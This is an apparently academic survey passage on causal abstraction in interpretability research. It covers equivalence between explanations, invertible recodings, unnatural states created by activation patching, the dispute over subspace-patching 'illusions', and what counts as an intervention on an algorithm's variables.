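One way to compare models with different variables is to look only at the variables they share. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, counts two models as equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information that their shared variables can express. The number of steps between a cause and its effect is not essential, so a model with E = C is equivalent, with respect to C and E, to one with D = C and E = D.

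Beckers requires agreement both on which settings are enough to produce which outcomes and on which variables are causal ancestors of which. An example shows why the requirement about ancestors matters. In one model, X = D and Y = D, so X is a by-product of D and has no effect on Y. Another model adds a variable V:

X = D, V = D, Y = (V and X) or D.

The same settings of D and X are enough to fix Y in both models. But in the larger model, X affects Y if someone forces V to be true while D is false, so Beckers counts the models as different.

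This standard distinguishes M from M* if we treat B1 and D1 as the same variable, because setting that variable to 0 affects C differently in the two models. If the models share only the inputs and C, we can't state that disagreement. We therefore have to decide which variables are shared before we can apply the standard. The standard also can't show that W1 is V1 with its labels swapped. Beckers leaves mappings between different variables to future work.

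Sun and Toneva avoid matching variables by comparing the networks that implement each algorithm. They use a measure called *congruity* to estimate whether two networks implement the same algorithm. For each network, they make a variant by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then test whether the network's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how accurately a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. Congruity is near 0 if the variant is always closer and near 1 if each is closer about half the time.

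They tested the measure on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. With 100 transformers built for each algorithm, congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

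Congruity therefore detects known differences, but using linear maps already assumes which recodings leave an explanation the same. Over the sixteen inputs of the XNOR example, B2 is uncorrelated with D1, D2 and C, so a linear map can't recover B2 from M*, even though B2 equals XNOR(D1, D2).

Sun and Toneva also explain why sameness needs a restriction like this. Any two networks that give the same answers share a trivial description with a single step from input to output. If sharing one description at any level of detail were enough, all networks that give the same answers would count as having the same algorithm.

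They also prove that if two circuits compute the same function and each has a variable that never affects the output, some translation turns one into the other. The proof works because a single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers without loss, so an unused variable can hold the rest of the other circuit. Like the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, this result shows how little an invertible function has to preserve. Sun and Toneva conclude that we must fix the variables of an explanation and limit which maps are allowed.

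They also prove that two algorithms have exactly the same implementations if each is an abstraction of the other and combining a permitted alignment map with the translation between the algorithms always gives another permitted map. M and M* meet this condition if we permit every invertible recoding, but the standard does not determine whether we should.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries, for a model to be interpretable to a given user. In the simplest case, a symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the output the same (*The Standard Interpretable Model*, 2026). For example, replacing *z* with −*z* leaves its absolute value the same.

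Two of the four conditions concern translation. The first requires a translation to preserve concepts. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, while translating it as "un" is not. This condition does not distinguish B1 from D1, since both are 1 on exactly the inputs where A1 equals A2.

The other condition is that the user must be able to reason about the model's structure. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, a student who reasons only in linear terms cannot simulate a probabilistic XOR model, but a researcher who can also handle piecewise-linear functions can. This condition could separate M from M* for someone who can follow only two-input gates, because they can follow all of M but not the four-input mechanism of D2. It would not separate them for someone who can follow both. But Barbiero and colleagues set out to define interpretability, and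 a person may understand two models that are not the same.

### Causes and by-products

One objection to translation is that it would count two explanations as equivalent even when they disagree about what causes what. The translation turns D1 into B1, but D1 is a by-product that affects nothing in M*, while B1 is a cause of C in M.

The same trick works on a textbook case. Suppose that an amount of smoking, S, stains the fingers by F = S and damages the lungs by L = S, and that the risk of cancer is R = L. Stained fingers are a by-product here. Now replace L with E = L − F, the lung damage in excess of what the stains would suggest. This is invertible, since L = E + F, and the model becomes

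F = S, E = 0, R = E + F.

In the new variables, stained fingers cause cancer. Setting F to 0 and leaving E alone brings the risk down to 0.

But in the old variables, that intervention both cleans the fingers and repairs the lungs. If someone only scrubs their fingers, F falls to 0, E rises to S, and the risk stays at S. Both models predict this. The translation has changed which physical changes count as setting F alone, without producing a false prediction about any physical change.

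Woodward requires an intervention to reach the effect only through the chosen variable. Whether a treatment meets this requirement depends on the variables used, so the requirement does not settle which description is right. In the old variables, a treatment that both cleans the fingers and repairs the lungs breaks the requirement, because it also lowers the risk through L. In the new variables, the same treatment meets the requirement, because it changes F, leaves E at 0 and affects R only through F.

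For neural networks, part of the answer is that a candidate explanation includes an alignment map. Suppose two researchers identify the same neuron as B1 and as D1, and the one who proposes M reads B2 from a second neuron. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), M then predicts that holding the first neuron at 0 will change the answer, while M* predicts that it won't, so these are rival explanations and one experiment can decide between them. They become a single explanation only if M's map identifies B2 with XNOR(D1, D2), so that setting B1 alone means changing both D1 and D2.

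This answer doesn't help if we allow any map, because a network built exactly like M* then counts as implementing M. Geiger and colleagues accept this, as they do for other contrived maps. But they say that if a child solved the pair-comparison task using M*, we might not want to attribute the child's success to representing whether the two faces match.

They suggest that B1 could exist in M* as an operation instead of a component. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the compound change for "set B1 to 1" leaves every variable as it was, while the change for "set B1 to 0" flips the output. In that sense, M* already represents the first pair as equal.

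However, whether disabling a component changes the answer is a matter of fact. Disabling D1 in M* never changes the answer, while holding B1 at a fixed value in M sometimes does. An engineer deciding which component to remove needs to know this difference, even if both circuits implement M in the broad sense.

### Which recodings to permit

A useful restriction would allow harmless relabelling but exclude recodings that turn by-products into causes. The table compares four restrictions by applying each to four recodings. In each row, we may also add constants, so W1 = 1 − V1 counts as a reflection.

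| Permitted recodings | Swapping true and false | 20-degree rotation | Stained fingers as a cause | M* into M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible function | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Invertible linear functions | allowed | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Rotations and reflections | allowed | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| One variable at a time | allowed | excluded | excluded | excluded |

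Requiring recodings to be linear excludes the one from M* to M, because no linear function computes XNOR. But the stained-fingers recoding uses only subtraction, which is linear, so this requirement does not always preserve the distinction between causes and by-products.

Rotations exclude that recoding because they keep the axes at right angles. If one axis measures only finger stains, the other must measure only lung damage, so changing the stains doesn't affect the lungs. But a 45-degree rotation gives one axis proportional to F + L and another proportional to L − F. Moving along the F + L axis changes the risk because it changes damage along with stains, so the stains, a by-product, are now half of a variable that causes the risk.

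The strictest rule lets us rename variables and relabel the values of each one separately. Setting one variable in one explanation then always corresponds to setting one variable in the other, so the translation can't turn a cause into a by-product or the reverse. Causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from data, often aims for a similar standard. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that its results typically identify variables up to a simple equivalence, such as reordering and rescaling.

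This rule would be too strict for alignment maps, since it excludes the 20-degree rotation. But a researcher can use one class of functions to find variables in a network and a narrower class to decide whether two explanations are the same. The researcher could then use rotations to connect neurons to V1 and V2, but count two algorithms as the same only if relabelling turns one into the other. Under this policy, the W1 and W2 version of the AND algorithm is not a new explanation, but M and M* are still different explanations.

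Distinguishing two explanations does not tell us which one to prefer. Spirtes showed in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that two sets of variables connected by a non-trivial translation can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. *Green and grue causal variables* extends the result to linear models and examines how far simplicity or the possibility of intervening can help us choose. Woodward (2016) assumes in *The problem of variable choice* that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them within an interventionist approach.

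Which XNOR circuit is simpler depends on what we count. M has six arrows and M* has seven, or five if we drop the idle D1. The truth tables of all the mechanisms have 12 rows in total for M, 22 for M*, and 18 for M* without D1. We can't tell from either count which circuit someone actually built.

Interventions can determine causal direction, but only once we say which actions count as elementary. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) defines causal direction relative to a set of these "elementary actions". For X to cause Y, some of them must change how often X takes each value without changing how Y depends on X, and others must change how Y depends on X without changing how often X takes each value.

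Suppose the only elementary actions are a treatment that cleans the fingers and repairs the lungs together, and one that repairs only the lungs. The joint treatment changes F but preserves the relation between F and R, while the lung treatment preserves F but changes that relation. So by this definition, stained fingers cause cancer. If we also allow scrubbing the fingers, the definition no longer counts stained fingers as a cause, because scrubbing changes both F and its relation to R.

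Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for language models. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them. Inside a network, however, researchers can change any neuron alone or any group of neurons together, so the possible interventions do not determine which ones to treat as elementary.

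## Interventions that put the network in states it never reaches

The swap that refuted the neuron-by-neuron map of the AND network put the hidden layer at (0.60, 0.94), which none of the four inputs produces. A state is *natural* if some input produces it in an undisturbed run, and *unnatural* otherwise. Under the neuron-by-neuron map, twelve of the sixteen swaps lead to unnatural states. The other four change nothing, because base and source are the same, so the map passes them all. If we permitted only natural states, this map would therefore pass every permitted swap, as would the 20-degree map, whose sixteen swaps all lead to natural states.

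A larger set of interventions can thus remove more candidates, but some of the added tests may concern conditions that never arise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example that misleads in two ways at once. A layer has four activations, and the network decides by the sign of

y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4.

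On every input, h1 equals h2, so they cancel and the average of h3 and h4 determines y. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. If we run the first input but take h2 from the second, the state becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and y falls to −1.

An explanation that ignores h1 and h2 predicts that this intervention changes nothing, so it fails, even though it is correct on every input. An explanation in which h2 determines the decision passes, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks.

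### How patching leaves the natural states

Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. With coordinates measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or about 41 percent farther out than the edge.

Many patches between points of the disc stay inside it, but some leave it. Grant and colleagues prove that patching is guaranteed to stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

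Whether swapping a coordinate produces a new state therefore depends on the choice of axes. On the AND network, the rotated coordinates Y1 and Y2 take all four combinations of 0 and 1, so swapping one of them never produces a new state. Swapping H1 or H2 can, because some combinations of their values never occur. The input-restricted interventions in the theorem on unrestricted maps can also produce new states, by combining values that never occur together.

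To see how common this is in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds to a state the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features. Researchers often put the rewritten state back into the model.
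- Boundless DAS swaps learned coordinates between runs.

They compared altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two comparable sets of natural states. They say this alone does not make the methods invalid.

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. A theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that if the vector is random, the result almost surely matches no prompt's activations. But this is true of almost any change, because prompts produce only countably many states. It is more useful to ask how far a state is from the states that prompts produce, and whether the difference affects what the network does next.

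### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states a *divergence*. A divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later computation. In the AND network, for example, O = H1 + H2 − 1.8. Adding 1 to H1 and subtracting 1 from H2 turns the natural state (0.60, 1.28) into (1.60, 0.28), which no input produces, but O is still 0.08. The *null space* of the next layer's weights is the set of changes that cancel in this way.

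A divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose a variable affects the output only through its sign, but its size rises and falls with that of another variable. Swapping its value between an input where both are large and one where both are small creates a combination that never occurs without intervention, but the output doesn't change if the sign stays the same.

A *pernicious* divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under the intervention. In Grant and colleagues' example, four activations feed three units. Each unit outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

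u1 = 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5

u2 = h2 − 0.5

u3 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states, and the difference between the average A state and the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show the result of adding this difference to the B states.

| State | Origin | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
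|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to A, as we would expect if the added vector carried the class. But when we start from (0, 0, 1, 0), the new answer comes entirely from u3, which is inactive on all four natural states.

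Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Every unit then outputs 0 and the network answers B, which is the wrong answer for the average of the two A states. No input produces this mixture either, so restricting interventions to mixtures of natural states does not guarantee that the network stays in states it can reach.

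A hidden pathway may also change the answer only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third answer, C, and a context value *v*. On natural states, the network never answers C when *v* is below 1. The altered state with u3 active leads to A when *v* is below 0.75 and to C when it is above. A researcher who tested only values of *v* below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

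Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Activating u3 is no problem for the claim that adding the vector changes the answer, but it undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises A. Adding 1 to H1 and subtracting 1 from H2 is harmless if the claim is about O, but not if it is about how much H1 alone contributes. A researcher might even make this change on purpose, to check that the weights cancel it. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

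This makes the distinction hard to automate. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) flags patched states that lie far from the natural ones, and labels them harmless if they have a small effect on the output and pernicious if they have a large one. The warning is useful, but the rule does not depend on the claim being tested, and an effect that is small in one context may be large in another.

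### Training maps to stay closer to natural states

DAS normally scores a map only on the final answers, so it does not discourage maps that use unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each swap, the algorithm determines which values its variables should have afterwards. The researchers average natural states that have those values and penalise the map according to how far the swapped state is from that average.

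Adding this penalty to Boundless DAS with a small weight reduced the divergence on a seven-billion-parameter model without lowering IIA. In a simpler artificial task with ten classes, maps were trained on the penalty alone, applied only to the coordinates of the variables being swapped. The earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 under ordinary training, and IIA stayed above 99 percent.

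Maps with less divergence also had higher IIA on classes they were not trained on. Across thirty trained maps, divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in that score. This is evidence that staying close to natural states has practical value, but the task was artificial and had only two relevant dimensions.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence and that reducing divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. The penalty's target can also be unnatural, since it may be an average of several states. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead trains a generative model on activations, and this model can help keep steered states close to natural ones.

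### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already raised the problem of unnatural states in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warning that patching a direction in activation space can create a pathway instead of finding one. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state (h1, h2, h3) is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2·h2 + h3, so the signal passes through h3. They call h1 *disconnected* because it never affects the output, and h2 *dormant* because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

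Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, but only along the diagonal direction between h1 and h2. The patch replaces the projection of (1, 0, 1) onto this direction with that of (5, 0, 5), which gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The difference in h1 between the two runs has activated h2, but the output is the same as it would be if the diagonal direction carried x.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by using DAS on the indirect object identification task. They searched for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. One search covered the hidden activations of an MLP layer, which processes each text position separately and which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

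Each MLP layer turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so changes to the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the layer's output. The researchers patched each direction with and without the part they considered disconnected, and also replaced the whole state at the same place. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name scores higher on average.

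| Place | What they patched | Reduction in margin | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer | direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer | whole state | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream | learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

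In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole state slightly helps the model. When the researchers ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights, they found an even stronger direction. They concluded that such directions depend more on where the layer sits than on what it computes, and called the result an interpretability illusion.

Another possibility they considered is that the layer really contains two signals that normally cancel, and patching one direction separates them. They thought this less likely, partly because their argument predicts such a direction in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part.

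Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They reproduced the main measurements, with an IIA of about 4 percent in the MLP layer and 70 percent in the residual stream. In their view, 4 percent means that DAS found nothing in the MLP layer. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a partial effect still matters, because several components usually contribute to the answer, and three effects of this size together would change it.

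Wu and colleagues also tested h3 in the copying network by removing its disconnected part. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part gives an output of 1.8, so h3, which both sides regard as a genuine direction, keeps only 20 percent of its effect.

This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. At that length, the patch gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. But the diagonal direction then passes the test too, because the part that remains also points along the output weights (0, 2, 1). The copying network is therefore not evidence that this test separates genuine directions from illusory ones.

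Wu and colleagues object more generally that natural variation will usually include some directions that later weights cancel, so a faithful representation may include them too. They add that interchange interventions stay within the states that inputs can produce. Some input does produce each swapped value, but the resulting state is sometimes one that no input produces, as with (3, 2, 1).

### What later experiments have settled

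Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether DAS uses hidden pathways when they exist. They planted extra pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They switched the pathways off to check whether an intervention had relied on them. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" and matching a verb to its subject.

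When the pathways drove neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful swaps on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the figure ranged from 0.2 to 76 percent and was lowest in GPT-2 small, where DAS mostly found the model's own mechanism. A high IIA can therefore come from a pathway that the model does not normally use.

The distance between a patched state and natural states does not reliably reveal whether a swap succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were, by two common measures of distance. Activity later in the network is more informative. Liu and Chen held later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This identified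 most of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons had left their normal ranges.

They then applied this check to the original models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception came when they prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30 percent of its successes on the verb task then showed signs of the wrong mechanism.

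These results suggest that the form of the problem this check can detect is rare in ordinary use. But it caught at most 2.6 percent of cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range and only the combination of activations was new. Nobody knows how common such pathways are in models where none were planted.

The size of an effect needs careful interpretation even when the direction is genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the residual-stream direction in Makelov and colleagues' study has a larger effect than replacing the whole state, 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that an estimate from patching one component also includes interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

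The experiments have confirmed that hidden pathways can mislead DAS but have not settled what to call the result. Some researchers now design their methods to avoid the problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that vary almost independently, so that swapping one is less likely to create an unnatural combination. It also patches only the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

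### A tie that only unnatural states can break

Two candidate explanations of the copying network use the same algorithm, in which one intermediate variable copies x and the output copies that variable. One candidate reads the variable from h3, and the other from h1 + h2, the diagonal direction. Every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so both read x correctly and predict the right output. The table compares them on one natural state and four unnatural ones.

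| Hidden state | How we reach it | Output | Prediction from h3 | Prediction from h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 5) | input 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0, 5) | input 1, h3 patched from input 5 | 5 | 5 | **1** |
| (3, 2, 1) | input 1, diagonal patched from input 5 | 5 | **1** | 5 |
| (3, 0, 1) | input 1, h1 set to 3 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| (0, 1, −1) | input 1, (−1, 1, −2) added | 1 | **−1** | 1 |

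The h3 candidate passes its own swap, which changes only h1, and the diagonal candidate fails it. The results reverse for the diagonal candidate's swap, which adds (−1, 1, −2). Only the full formula, 2·h2 + h3, predicts the result in every row.

Makelov and colleagues would call this tie an illusion, produced by a test that checks only whether each candidate's own patch works. Wu and colleagues describe the same network as a case of multiple causal abstractions. In their view, both candidates are correct relative to interventions drawn from the data, and intervening on more of the hidden state can distinguish the two. The two groups disagree about whether the tie shows a weak test or explanatory degeneracy.

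The copying example can't settle the question, because rotating the network's axes swaps the roles of the two directions, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that GPT-2 is different because swapping the roles there would mix activations from the MLP layer with those from the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between such components meaningful because attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work. Their conclusion therefore depends on both the patching results and a view about which parts of the network are real units. Someone who counts only natural states would call the tie genuine, but would first have to justify giving those states special status.

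## Which change to the network counts as which intervention

An explanation makes predictions about its own variables, such as what happens when we set V1 to true, but an experimenter can only change neurons. Even after agreeing on the permitted interventions, we have to say which change to the neurons counts as setting V1 to true. If we may choose that change after seeing the result, we can protect any explanation from refutation.

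Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, study this problem for causal models in general. They use *action* for something a person does in the world, such as prescribing a diet, and *intervention* for an operation on a mathematical model, such as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant. People often call both interventions. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions. Without one, a model makes no testable predictions about actions.

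### A prediction that cannot fail

They introduce the problem with a dialogue in which Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, that follow a joint normal distribution. Both have mean 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Two models fit these data equally well. In one, A causes B, and B equals A plus independent noise. In the other, B causes A, and A equals half of B plus independent noise.

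Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual mean of 0 and variance of 1. The reverse model, in which B causes A, predicts that A will have mean 2.5 and variance 0.5. The table lists Omar's three attempts at the intervention, a fourth, imaginary attempt, and the replies a defender of the reverse model could give.

| Attempt | A | B | Sofia (A causes B) | Defender of the reverse model |
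|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 2, variance 4 | mean 0, variance 7 | "You didn't set B to 5" | "You didn't set B to 5" |
| 2 | always 1 | always 5 | "You also changed A" | "You also changed A" |
| 3 | mean 0, variance 1 | always 5 | "As I predicted" | "You also changed A" |
| 4 (imaginary) | mean 2.5, variance 0.5 | always 5 | "You also changed A" | "As I predicted" |

Sofia concludes from the third attempt that A causes B. But she accepted that attempt as the right intervention only because the result matched her prediction. She is now claiming that if Omar makes B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A, then B will equal 5 and A will have its usual distribution. This is true whether A causes B or B causes A.

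### The impossibility result

Sofia's rule follows the usual definition, in which an intervention changes only the mechanisms of the chosen variables. When this definition is used as an interpretation, an action counts as an intervention on B only if it sets B as intended, leaves every other mechanism as the model describes it, and adds no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action then counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the result the model predicts for that intervention. This makes the interpretation circular, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data.

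Hauser and Bühlmann's results on which graphs an intervention can distinguish don't contradict this. They take it as settled which intervention each experiment performs.

One might hope to avoid the circle by setting out reasonable conditions for an interpretation. Jørgensen and colleagues consider these four:

- **D1.** If an action produces the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
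- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's graph does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any interpretation meeting D1–D4 is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as some intervention *d*. The result is consistent with the graph by D4, so the model has some intervention *b*, perhaps one that changes every variable, for which it predicts exactly this result. If we add *b* to the list, the action counts as *b* by D1 and still counts as *d* by D3. The model must then predict the same result for both by D2. The prediction for *d* was therefore correct, so no action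 that counts as *d* can contradict the model.

### What it costs to escape the circle

To make a model refutable, we have to give up at least one condition. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways of doing so.

| Rule | Gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count only interventions that cut variables off from their causes | D1 | An action that cuts off one variable and merely alters another can refute a good model |
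| Count an action as an intervention on any variable it sets as intended, whatever else it changes | D2 | An action that changes several variables can refute a good model |
| Let the choice depend on the other interventions listed | D3 | The authors give one such rule and do not expect it to be useful |
| Accept actions that create new dependencies | D4 | Models that link every pair of variables still cannot fail |
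| Count only the simplest actions that the second rule accepts | D1 and D2 | We need a measure of simplicity that does not come from the model |

Omar's second attempt shows how harsh the second rule is. The attempt set B to 5, so it counts as an intervention on B, even though it also fixed A at 1. Both models predicted that A would still vary, so this one attempt refutes both.

The harshness is sometimes justified. Suppose a heart-disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. If LDL and HDL vary independently and by the same amount, the score rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts a rise of 0.5 when we raise the total by 1. But raising LDL alone by 1 also raises the total by 1, and the score rises by 2. Either of the first two rules counts this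 as an intervention on total cholesterol, so the model fails. Sofia's rule accepts only actions that raise LDL and HDL equally, and for those the prediction is correct.

The simplicity rule is closest to ordinary scientific practice. If we pay people to smoke for a week and they start exercising to compensate, most of us would say we hadn't tested smoking alone, because there was a simpler way to take up smoking. But the result of a test depends on how we measure simplicity. In another of the paper's examples, someone chooses among six positions, three on the left and three on the right. The middle left position gives a penalty, and the other two left positions give a reward. A model predicts that going left leads to a reward two times in three. The model passes if the simplest way to go left is to pick a left position at random, but it fails if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps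 and the middle position is nearest.

### Setting a neuron and setting a variable

In a neural network, the actions are changes to activations. "Set H1 to 0.60" fully describes one, but "set V1 to true" does not. The table shows four changes to the AND network on the input [0, 1], where V1 is normally false and V2 is true. According to the algorithm, V1, V2 and the answer should all be true after V1 is set to true. The last two columns use the neuron-by-neuron map, which reads V1 from H1 and V2 from H2.

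| Change to the network | O | Answer | Standard rule counts it as | Does Sofia's rule accept it as setting V1 to true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to 0.94 | 0.08 | T | setting V1 | yes |
| H1 to 0.60 | −0.26 | F | setting V1 | **no** |
| H1 to 0.60 and O to 0.10 | 0.10 | T | setting V1 and the output | yes |
| H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28 | 0.08 | T | setting V1 and V2 | yes |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives the standard rule, under which a change to the network counts as an intervention on the algorithm if the network states allowed by the change translate into exactly the algorithm states allowed by the intervention. Since the map translates 0.60 to true, setting H1 to 0.60 counts as setting V1 to true, and the second row refutes the explanation. Under Sofia's rule, that row would be a failed attempt at the intervention and would not count against the explanation.

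A less blatant way to rescue the neuron-by-neuron explanation is to stipulate that setting V1 to true means setting H1 to 0.94, setting V2 to true means setting H2 to 1.28, and setting either variable to false means setting its neuron to 0. The explanation then predicts the right answer on all four inputs, whether we set V1, V2 or both. This rule is not circular, because we fix it in advance and it could have failed, but we chose the numbers because we knew they would work. The explanation also now makes no prediction about setting H1 to 0.60, even though H1 has that value whenever the input is [1, 1].

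Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the general requirement that the neuron-by-neuron map violates. Two low-level values that a map gives the same label must have the same effects on the other high-level variables. In their example, an analyst groups three insurance plans into "cheap" and "expensive". The insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under the other, so the effect of giving someone "a cheap plan" is undefined.

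They propose treating the high-level intervention as a random choice among its low-level versions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) similarly assigns a probability to each way of carrying out an intervention. If both cheap plans are equally likely, the chance of approval is 0.5. One of the two insurance companies in the example sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, so its chance is 0.74. The other company sells them in the reverse proportions, so its chance is 0.26. The intervention now has a definite effect, but that effect depends on the weights. In the AND network, choosing 0.94 and 0.60 equally often would make the answer to [0, 1] true half the time, which is an accurate summary but no longer the AND algorithm.

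*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how they carry out each high-level intervention. To change total cholesterol, for example, they might allow only a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. A model of total cholesterol may then be accurate for those diets but inaccurate for others.

### Whether full access removes the problem

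*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that in interpretability the low-level model is perfectly known, so one could reply that these difficulties arise only in other sciences.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept this reply for neurons. They argue that causal abstraction usually leads to an infinite regress, because we refer to a lower-level model to say which actions count as interventions on a high-level one, which raises the same question about the lower-level model. With neural networks, the regress stops at the activations, because engineers built the network to be a particular causal model. Even the circular interpretation is acceptable there, because although other models might also satisfy it, we have independent grounds for choosing the one that the engineers built.

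We have no such grounds for the variables of an algorithm. In the sentence about Mary and John, "set the subject's name to Mary" could mean changing a word in the prompt, replacing all the activations at that position, or replacing only their component along one learned direction. These changes can have different effects. When Makelov and colleagues tried to swap the order of the names in GPT-2 small's residual stream, swapping the component along a learned direction changed more answers than replacing the whole state. With full access to the network, we can measure both effects exactly, but this doesn't determine which change was the intervention on the order of the names.

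Researchers usually choose the map by training it to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, as in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). This resembles Sofia's rule, because the results partly determine which change counts as the intervention.

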